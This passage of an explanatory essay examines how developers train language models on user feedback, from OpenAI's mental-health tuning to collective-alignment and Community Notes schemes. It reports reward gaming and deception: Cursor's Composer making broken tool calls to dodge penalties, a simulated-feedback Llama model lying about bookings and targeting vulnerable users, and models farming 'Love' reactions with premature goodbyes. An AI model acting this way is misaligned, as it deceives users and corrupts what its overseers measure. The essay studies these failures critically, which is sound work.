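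OpenAI published the results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. For each area, staff wrote a detailed guide to good and bad responses, checked it with outside experts, trained the model to follow it and measured the change. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal answers, rating responses or giving advice.

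| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users whose conversations showed signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages that showed signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses relative to GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired responses in an automated test, before and after | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

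ChatGPT had reached 500 million weekly users that April, and 0.15% of them would be 750,000 people. The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

OpenAI cautioned that these estimates could change a lot because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. At its estimated rate, about 100 messages in a million would show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 of these and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, it would produce about 1,000 false positives, and only about one flagged message in 12 would be a real case. A small change in the detector's error rate would greatly change the estimate.

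The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. Undesired responses about psychosis and mania fell by 89% in the automated test (from 73% of responses to 8%), by an estimated 65% in real use and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two figures are relative to an earlier GPT-5. Both the clinicians and the automated test used conversations chosen to be difficult. OpenAI gave no absolute failure rate for real use, so the 65% fall could be from 10% of responses to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

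OpenAI made the estimates for real use and ran the automated tests itself. It described the clinicians who graded responses as independent, but it had recruited them through its own network, whose members also wrote ideal answers. Some graders may therefore have shared the idea of a good answer that OpenAI had trained the model to follow. The graders agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's annotators (73%), so clinical training evidently doesn't remove disagreement.

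All these figures measure how well ChatGPT's responses followed OpenAI's guides, not what happened to the people who read those responses. A better response to someone considering suicide is surely worth having, but only a study that followed users could measure how much it helped.

Later corrections should be quicker. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models, so its staff will not have to define those measures again.

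### What followed in 2026

The re-tuning changed the default model, but some paying users were still choosing GPT-4o. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but soon restored it after users objected, Futurism reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want", according to The Decoder.

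On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the decision. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chatted with GPT-4o each day, which would be 500,000 people out of 500 million users.

By then OpenAI faced several lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, counted eight, while Futurism reported nearly a dozen. The lawsuits alone don't establish that the model caused a death.

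The withdrawal was also incomplete. The retired models would remain available through the API, which lets programmers build OpenAI's models into their own products, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some users were already making their own substitutes, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These substitutes might have the qualities that made GPT-4o harmful to some people but lack the safeguards OpenAI had since added around it.

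In a further update, OpenAI described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk from signals spread over many messages. In internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries did not make everyday conversations worse, but also that comparing everyday answers would have given OpenAI no reason to add them. They cover self-harm and harm to others but not emotional reliance, which often takes longest to develop.

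### The argument for learning from release

Many AI developers defend iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, watching how people use it and improving it in stages. Their main argument is that real use reveals faults no test would have found, because nobody can fully predict how people will respond to a model's answers. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues make this point about programming in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*: "It’s much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

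OpenAI's experience with personal advice supports part of this. The company also needed real traffic to estimate how often users showed signs of distress. Another language model may not adequately replace users' own reports. In tests described in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), an AI judge tended to prefer answers produced without a user's feedback to answers produced with it. If the feedback identified real faults, the judge was favouring the wrong answers.

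Meta's paper *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each public release, Meta used new conversations to train the next version, then compared the two in a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased both how many days people used the characters and how much they used them.

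The exception was version 12. Meta's reward model had scored its answers above the previous version's for 70.7% of prompts from users, yet in the trial the amount of use fell by 2.9%. The policy had become better at scoring well on the reward model than at pleasing people, and real use revealed this within a week. There had been a possible warning before release, because the same kind of comparison on prompts from Meta's own testers gave version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%. Meta now treats a large gap between the two win rates, or a win rate above 65%, as a sign of trouble.

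Seven days is also too short to reveal slower harms. Meta's trial measured engagement, so a user who was becoming dependent on a character would have counted as a success. OpenAI's user trial of the April 2025 GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

Iterative deployment also exposes users to the faults that developers hope to learn about. This is easier to defend when the fault is a broken spreadsheet formula than when the model encourages a user's suicidal thoughts. Developers can reduce the harm by releasing a model to a small group first, but a small group is less likely to include the rare cases that the release was meant to find.

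### Retraining every five hours

The programming company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions in a cycle that takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues described the process in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model's weights, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the new version.

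Cursor's five-hour cycle has a technical advantage because nearly all the data come from the version being trained. If Cursor trained today's model on reactions to last month's, it would be rewarding or punishing behaviour that the current model might no longer produce.

In trials with users, edits by the retrained model were 2.28% more likely to remain in people's code. Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these results itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. The gains are modest, but a developer that can update its model several times a day could accumulate many of them.

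The system also rewarded two kinds of cheating. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward.

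Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch, since people with work to finish will notice an unhelpful model, and they describe each attempt to cheat as a bug report. That seems right for these two examples, because broken calls leave a record and a programmer can see within an hour whether the code is useful. They also say the result will be a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want", a condition that is hard to meet for a chatbot that gives advice about someone's marriage.

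Fast updates can make slow-developing harms harder to trace. A company that released a new version every five hours would release 134 versions in the 28 days that people needed to develop an attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Nobody would have used any one version for more than five hours. If users became more dependent over the month, the company could compare them with people it had kept on an unchanged version, but it would struggle to identify which of the 134 versions was responsible.

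### Training on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a model might learn if some of its users rewarded harmful answers. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical, so the researchers simulated the users with other language models. They collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a small, safety-trained Llama 3 model, trained the model on those ratings and repeated the process.

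Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal and rewarded it for agreeing. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to claim it had booked the tickets.

Williams and colleagues also tested whether other users' ratings would outweigh those of such users if they were rare. They made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

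Training can favour harmful encouragement even if only a few users reward it, provided the model can tell who they are. Suppose 2% of users, a vulnerable group, give 1 point for encouragement and nothing for sound advice, and the other 98% do the reverse. A model would earn an average of 0.98 by giving everyone sound advice, 0.02 by encouraging everyone, and 1.00 by encouraging only the vulnerable group. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none from that group.

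The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, but harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The models still scored better on standard safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

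These results come from simulations that the researchers designed to reward manipulation, and they acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. They argue that a model could learn to manipulate even if only a small share of real users gave such feedback. Ratings of Claude in *Who's in Charge?* suggest that some users do reward answers that could weaken their control over their own lives, but the ratings don't show that a model would learn to single out those users.

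A later experiment tested training on approval with real users, though it did not look for targeted manipulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly on "Love" reactions, the hearts users can attach to messages. They also rewarded helpfulness and safety separately, and varied the weight of the reward for hearts. Each version then answered at least 1 million user prompts.

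| Weight on "Love" | Change in "Love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye before the user had finished, sometimes repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Only about 1 message in 1,000 originally received a heart, so the 28% increase amounted to about one extra heart for every 3,600 messages.

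The largest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and companionship, where a pleasant tone may be least reliable as a sign of good advice. The reward model for hearts was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues don't recommend using it alone, and they consider the middle setting a reasonable balance. Across ten earlier models, they found that the reward model's predictions closely matched later changes in hearts in real use. Before release, a developer could use such a model to forecast how users will react and rely on other tests for decisions about safety.

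Training for Meta's AI characters relied on users' reactions even less. Nie and colleagues used comparisons by trained annotators as the main reward, because users' behaviour remained noisy after filtering. In the end, they predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions only to select examples for fine-tuning.

### When a policy shapes its own reward model

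Repeated RLHF can create a feedback loop even when annotators judge new answers. The current policy writes many of the answers they compare, and those comparisons retrain the reward model, so the policy influences the scores it will later receive. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show how this can go wrong.

Suppose the reward model scores confident answers too highly. The policy learns to write more of them, so they fill the next set of comparisons and the reward model gets less data about careful answers. If the reward model is also too simple to represent what people want, it may fit the new data without correcting its original mistake. More tuning then exploits that mistake further. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse.

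Standard algorithms contribute to the problem because they treat the current scores as fixed while they tune the policy. Gauthier and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy that took account of the next round of retraining would maximise a different score for each answer:

effective score = current score + effect of retraining on that answer

The second term estimates how much the policy's average reward would change if the answer had slightly more weight in the reward model's training data. In a simplified version, the researchers replace it with a correction for each answer:

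corrected score = r − w × (r − u) × s

Here r is the reward model's score, u is the answer's true value, s measures how easily training can move the score, and w is a weight the developer sets. If an overrated answer has r = 3, u = 1 and s = 0.5, its corrected score at w = 1 is 2. An accurately rated answer with r = u = 2.5 keeps its score of 2.5. The corrected method would therefore favour the accurately rated answer over the overrated one, reversing the preference of ordinary RLHF.

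Developers don't know an answer's true value, so Gauthier and colleagues also propose using the change in the answer's score between the reward model's last two versions instead. If retraining lowered the score, the earlier version had probably overrated the answer, so the method lowers the score further.

The experiments tested both methods on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using another small model in place of human annotators. A third model compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The version that could use the simulated annotator's preferences when selecting answers beat ordinary repeated RLHF on 440 questions and lost on 256. The practical version had a small advantage, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The proof assumes that the reward model's training has a single best solution, which is not generally true of large neural networks.

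In smaller simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple, and a more capable reward model often made ordinary RLHF work much better. This mechanism may therefore be less of a problem for developers of large models. The correction also relies on annotators recognising the overrated answers. If annotators believe a confident falsehood, retraining will raise its score, and a policy that anticipates the retraining will have a stronger incentive to produce it.

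### Repeated selection

Even accurate feedback can narrow a model's answers if developers apply it repeatedly. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop between a developer and the public. The developer selects some of a model's outputs and trains the next model to reproduce them. The public then shares or approves some of the new model's outputs, which join the data for the next round. Both choose according to the Bradley–Terry model.

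A slight preference can make one style of answer dominate in this loop. Suppose two styles start out equally common, and each round of selection from a large batch favours the first by 55 to 45. The first style makes up 55% of answers after one round, 88% after ten and 98% after 20, even though nobody's preference has grown stronger.

If the developer and the public have some favourite outputs in common, only those survive in the long run. If they have none in common, the developer's favourites survive, because it selects first, and the public influences only which of them remain. Falahati and colleagues prove that when the two sets of favourites differ, no process of this kind can have all three of these properties:

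- Outputs that only the developer likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both survive.
- The developer and the public have equal influence.
- The final result doesn't depend on how common each output was at the start.

The theorem covers an idealised loop in which preferences never change, each model reproduces its training data perfectly, and selected outputs eventually far outnumber the original data. The experiments were also simple. In one, a developer and a public who both wanted four-word sentences trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and its sentences settled at that length within ten rounds. Real developers can add fresh human writing and keep their older data. Falahati and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding new data to the old, instead of replacing it each time, prevented models from degenerating.

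If a system does resemble this loop, faster retraining makes the narrowing happen sooner. Twenty rounds would take nearly four years at the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, about one every ten weeks, but just over four days with a new version every five hours.

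## What would public and continuing feedback change?

A developer that retrains its model every five hours still chooses whose reactions to collect and what to reward. Several projects have tried to give the public a say in those choices by asking people to help write a model's rules or to rate its outputs.

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they produce | How it enters training | Who has the last word |
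|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | Principles, and votes on them | A model judges answers against the principles | Anthropic |
| Collective alignment | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Views on how models should behave | OpenAI revises its model specification | OpenAI |
| Democratic fine-tuning | Participants in an online process | A map of the values they consider wise in each situation | A reward model scores answers against the map | Whoever sets the rule for counting votes |
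| Community feedback | Volunteers on a social network | Ratings of short notes | Predicted ratings become the reward | Volunteers decide which notes appear, and the developer decides how the model changes |

### A constitution from the public

Whoever writes the principles for Constitutional AI helps to shape the model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried giving this task to the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography, but screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, an online tool for proposing short statements and voting on other people's. They proposed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and off-topic statements.

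The researchers chose among these using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. If 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller group support a statement, about 79% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution.

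*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises the experiment as a step towards more democratic training but objects that it still uses a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. Each of the two groups has something close to a veto, because a statement fails if less than 72.3% of either group agrees. But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If disabled people made up 5% of each group and all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, it would score 0.90 and pass easily. The veto can also block a justified complaint. If everyone in the smaller group wanted a safeguard and 60% of the larger group agreed, the safeguard would score 0.60 and fail, even though 74% of all participants supported it.

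The researchers made other choices that affected the result. They set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. They removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. They also did not ask participants what the model should do when two principles conflict.

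About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human feedback on helpfulness, so annotators' comparisons still influenced both models. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. It did about as well in mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%) and general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%), and people's comparisons of the two models showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The models' harm ratings differed slightly, but the paper labels that score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

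The public model's answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions less closely than the other model's, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. That seems consistent with the participants' wish for an impartial chatbot. People who want impartiality don't want a chatbot to repeat their own politics, so a close match with opinion polls would have been the wrong goal.

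Of the three limits of RLHF, this procedure does the most to address private judgements. Huang and colleagues published the principles and the anonymised votes, and participants could read one another's proposals, though they could not discuss them. The procedure also replaces a simple average with a rule that requires support from both groups, but it still produces one constitution for everyone, at one date. Developers learn nothing new from it about slow harms, and it did not oblige Anthropic to use the public's constitution in its products.

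### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI began with a grant programme in 2023, choosing 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), a recorded talk, product manager Teddy Lee said he didn't think any single small group could be trusted always to make the best choices for humanity. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on one of the funded teams, explained why general rules are not enough. For example, a rule telling a chatbot to consider both sides of political issues doesn't fit a question about how the Green Party's policy on carbon emissions compares with those of three other Canadian parties. His team proposed collecting such cases, asking experts to judge them, and using the judgements to write more precise rules.

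By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, whose views largely matched the company's model specification, the Model Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI's staff adopted some changes and deferred or set aside others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a second-hand summary, put the agreement at 80% and said that participants came from more than 50 countries.

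A thousand people from 50 countries is an average of 20 per country. If a country were evenly divided on a question, a random sample of 20 could easily show anything from 30% to 70% in favour. So the survey could reveal rules that people in many places dislike, but not what most people in any one country want.

In Coyne's terms, participants gave OpenAI evidence but had no authority over it. When OpenAI publishes which suggestions it rejected, critics can more easily fault the company for ignoring them, but they can't reverse the decision. That gives the public little power, even though the project began from doubts about leaving the choice to a small group.

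*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset from OpenAI, records people's reasons as well as their choices. It pairs contested prompts with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that explain why a crowd preferred some answers to others. For the earlier comparison about South Africa's president, a rubric could list the correct name and the advice to check a current source as separate criteria. Scores derived from the rubrics predicted people's rankings in held-out data and revealed differences in behaviour between models in the GPT-5 family.

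In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. Repeated surveys would help with preferences that change, but less with harms that take time to appear, because respondents can only comment on behaviour they know about. OpenAI also still writes a single specification, although a specification can include instructions to treat users differently.

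### Moral graphs

Meaning Alignment's *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes another project that OpenAI funded. It argues that constitutions are too short to guide a model through people's medical decisions, disputes and private lives, and that nobody can check how models interpret them. It proposes something closer to case law, in which many people decide what a model should consider in particular situations.

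Each participant sees a difficult request to ChatGPT and talks to a chatbot about what ChatGPT should consider when it replies. The chatbot summarises the answer as a "values card", which the participant can correct. Participants then see other people's cards and choose the ones that seem wise for that request. Finally, they say whether any of those cards is more comprehensive than their own, meaning that a model that considered it would no longer need to consider theirs. The choices and comparisons form a moral graph.

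To train a model, a developer would find the part of the graph that deals with similar requests and select the wisest considerations there. A reward model would then score how well each answer acts on them. The hardest step is deciding which considerations are wisest. Suppose 100 people discuss the user who wants to leave their job and write a novel:

- Sixty start with "warn them about money", then decide that "help them plan for the risk" is more comprehensive.
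- Thirty start with planning, then decide that "help them work out what they want" is more comprehensive.
- Ten start with helping the user work out what they want, and don't change their minds.

If each vote goes to the most comprehensive value that the voter endorsed, planning wins by 60 to 40. But Meaning Alignment suggests that votes could also transfer to values preferred by people the voters trust. The 60 trusted the people who proposed planning, and those people preferred to help the user work out what they want. If the 60 votes transfer to that value, it wins with all 100, although most of the voters never considered it. Whoever runs the process decides how far votes can transfer, and Meaning Alignment acknowledges a possible trade-off between democratic legitimacy and wisdom.

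The process also reinterprets some of what people say. If someone's stated value is white supremacy, the chatbot looks for a motive behind it that others can relate to, such as protecting their community. This may uncover concerns that opponents share, but it could also hide a real conflict. Meaning Alignment says its process is not suitable for deciding which group should win and which should lose. A minority's complaint against a majority often requires such a decision.

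If it worked, a moral graph would let outsiders trace an answer to the values behind it and let different values govern different situations. It would stay up to date only if the process were repeated regularly. The team had not yet tested the design when it first published the plan, so the post offers no evidence that a model trained this way would be wiser.

### How agreement between opponents becomes a reward

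Community Notes, a system on the social network X, relies on volunteers who write short notes to correct posts or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another both rate it highly. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the core formula, which predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

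predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generously the user tends to rate. The factors f_u and f_n place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the algorithm infers from past ratings. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that on X this scale closely matches political ideology. The product f_u × f_n raises the predicted rating if the user and the note are on the same side, and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The remaining term, i_n, is the part of a note's support that viewpoint doesn't explain, and the algorithm uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

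Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally generous, so i_u is 0, and μ is 0.5. Everyone in the larger group rates note X helpful and everyone in the smaller group rates it unhelpful, so its average is 0.80. Note Y averages 0.75 in each group. The formula fits note X exactly with f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0, because viewpoint explains all of its support. It fits note Y's averages with f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.25. Note Y therefore scores higher, although note X has the higher average. The real algorithm also pulls these terms towards zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

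Li and colleagues propose using this score to train language models, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a new note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings to estimate the note's helpfulness score, i_n.
3. Tune the language model to write notes with high estimated scores.
4. Submit its notes to human raters, and use their ratings to improve the model further.

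The first step resembles the personal reward models that others have proposed, but the second replaces an average or a vote with agreement across viewpoints. In the earlier example, 60% of users valued answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.5, while 40% valued A at 0 and B at 1. If people rated the answers at those values and the two groups had viewpoints of −1 and +1, B would score 0.25 higher than A, which would correct RLHF's mistake.

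However, B would lead by the same margin if the first group made up 95% of users, even though A's average utility would then be 0.95 and B's only 0.53. Requiring agreement can protect a minority while leaving everyone else much worse off. It can also fail to protect a very small minority, because the algorithm infers the scale from ratings and may not treat such a group as a side.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If one side refuses to accept a true statement, a note containing it may never score high enough to appear. Li and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that raters on both sides wrongly believe. They expect a model trained only for high scores to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest also rewarding originality.

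### Results from writing notes

*Supernotes* (2024) tested whether AI could merge existing Community Notes into a better one. Participants rated the merged notes as more helpful than the best existing notes, and the Community Notes algorithm also scored them higher.

Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on X itself. Between November 2025 and January 2026, it published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same posts. More than 42,000 volunteers rated the notes. The researchers analysed individual ratings because comparing how many notes X displayed would have been misleading. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes often came first and received more ratings.

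After adjusting for differences between raters and notes, AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes on a 0-to-1 scale among politically neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The AI notes still did better overall when Li and Bakker recalculated the helpfulness scores using only people who had rated every note on a post (0.21 against 0.18). The study shows that AI can write notes with fairly broad appeal, but it doesn't test the training method, because the AI writer followed prompts and had no special training on community feedback.

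The nearest thing to a test comes from X's own staff. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the Community Writer, which uses two versions of the language model Grok. One version was trained further on Community Notes data to produce notes that people would find helpful. Over four weeks in June 2026, the Community Writer supplied 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, while needing only 22% of the ratings.

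These figures are impressive, but they describe the whole system, including components that select promising posts, reject weak drafts and delete notes that get poor early ratings. It's unclear from them how much the further training contributed, and Miller and colleagues don't name the algorithm they used for it.

It is also unclear how AI writers have affected the volunteers. Of the posts with an approved note, 42% had no proposal from a human writer. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. But people may also write less because the AI usually proposes a note first, a risk Li and colleagues had listed. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer's was the first surviving note 60% of the time.

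### Who the volunteers are, and who might deceive them

Community Notes draws on far more people than the 40 annotators behind InstructGPT, but its contributors volunteer, so they are not a representative sample of X's users or any wider population. A few enthusiasts can also do much of the work. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied notes that volunteers revise with an AI and found that experienced contributors dominated.

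De and colleagues also cite work by Truong and colleagues showing that biased raters can manipulate the system. Requiring agreement between opponents makes this harder, since a hundred like-minded accounts can't push a note through by themselves. But an organised group could build a left-leaning record with some accounts and a right-leaning one with others, then have both sets approve the same note. X publishes its algorithm and data, which helps both researchers looking for such schemes and groups planning them. If a developer trained a model on the ratings, a successful scheme could influence every note the model wrote afterwards.

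Openness is nevertheless the procedure's clearest advantage over ordinary RLHF. Outsiders can examine the ratings and recalculate the scores, as De and colleagues did. The procedure also combines judgements differently, and new ratings arrive every day. It is less useful for detecting slow harms, because volunteers rate only a note's text.

Collecting public feedback also takes time. X gives AI writers several lists of posts that may need a note. On the list that requires the most requests from users, half the posts are already more than ten hours old when they appear. On the largest list, which requires much less evidence of demand, the median age is about three hours. Waiting for more requests shows more reliably what the public wants, but more people will have read the misleading post by then.

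### Tang's case for assistants that communities control

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants to extend community feedback from notes to AI assistants. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang argues that a small circle of researchers and executives now decides how AI should behave for billions of people, and that no such group can know what is right for societies with different histories and values. Tang thinks social media companies made the same mistake when they tried to moderate the world's posts centrally, and points to Facebook's failure to stop disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar.

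Tang proposes that developers publish their specifications and that models cite the clause behind an answer. Users would be able to move their data to a competitor if they disliked how a company behaved. Communities would have their own assistants, trained to give answers that people with opposing views find reasonable.

The main evidence is Taiwan's response to scam advertising. In 2024, Tang saw a Facebook advertisement in which an AI-generated copy of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave investment advice in Mandarin. The government sent 200,000 random text messages asking people what to do about such scams. Then 447 people, who mirrored the population by age, education, region and occupation, deliberated in groups of ten. Tang reports that new laws won unanimous support in parliament within months and that by 2025 "the scam ads were gone".

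This account comes from someone who helped run the process, and it gives no count of scam advertisements before or after. Even a steep fall would not show that the deliberation caused it, since laws drafted by officials alone might have worked equally well. Only about one person took part for every 450 messages, so although participants were matched to the population on four characteristics, they may still have been unusually interested in politics or had more free time. The example is better evidence that ordinary people with different views can agree on proposals that a parliament will accept.

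Tang's example is weaker evidence about training AI. The participants discussed what to do about advertising, and Tang doesn't describe anyone training a model on their conclusions. Parliament could also compel companies to obey the resulting laws, whereas a public panel can't compel a developer to follow its advice unless the developer agrees to be bound or a government requires it.

The results from Community Notes don't settle the matter either, because thousands of people with different views can read and rate the same note, but usually only one person sees a chatbot's answer. X effectively needs at least ten ratings to approve a note. A developer could not collect that many for every private conversation, so it would have to rely on a reward model's predictions, including their errors. A scale that separates left from right may also be little use for judging an answer about whether someone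 should leave their job to write a novel. Community feedback seems most promising for answers about public controversies, where many people ask similar questions and the main disagreements are already known.

### What discussion adds

Polis and Community Notes let people react to one another's work, but they don't require a conversation, which could help in cases like the earlier example of the five-day water fast. Suppose 1 annotator in 10 knows how dangerous such a fast can be for someone with diabetes. If everyone votes alone, the other nine outnumber that person. If people talk in groups of ten, as they did in Taiwan, 65% of groups will include at least one person who can explain the danger. But if 1 annotator in 10 is confident and wrong, just as many groups will include such a person, which is why Coyne prefers independent judgement on questions of fact.

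Small teams wrote better fact-checking notes than individuals did in laboratory research by Juncosa and colleagues (2026), which De and colleagues cite. De and colleagues studied Collaborative Notes, a feature X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, volunteers rate it and suggest changes, and Grok writes a new version. The data covered 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts.

Notes generally became more helpful with repeated revision, though not at every step. Suggestions that challenged the draft's main claim helped most, and a person working alone might never hear such objections. But this finding comes from only 285 revisions, and the suggestions were not randomly assigned, so posts that attracted good objections may have differed from the rest in other ways.

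Collaborative notes also reached the public less often than notes written by people alone or AI alone, and they took longer to get a verdict. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major cause. The comparison may be unfair to collaboration, because most of these notes were on posts that had no other notes. Still, discussing and revising notes takes more of volunteers' limited time.

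Grok also selects which suggestions to adopt. It was most likely to accept factual corrections and added context, and it rarely accepted subjective judgements about policy. This selectivity may be sensible for a fact-checking note, but in a discussion about how a chatbot should treat grief or religion, it could exclude much of what people want to say.

In *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment*, Zent, Khadar and colleagues (2026) suggest working with groups that already hold such discussions. Members of an established online community share norms, have ways of settling disputes and know the setting in which they would use a model. Wikipedia's editors, for example, have helped to build models that judge the quality of edits, to collect the data for them and to check their results. Zent and colleagues propose that developers learn from a community's existing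 rules and debates, and track how the meaning of its values changes as members apply them to new cases.

Of all these proposals, this one has the best chance of catching effects that take months to appear. Regular members of a support forum might notice that newcomers had begun to rely on a chatbot and stopped answering one another. But Zent and colleagues argue for such projects without reporting a trial of one. A forum's current members also can't speak for people who left because they disliked its norms. The researchers warn that developers may consult a community for its data without giving it any influence. They cite the use of language models on r/changemyview, a Reddit debating forum, as a project that harmed members because it did not put them and their values at its centre.
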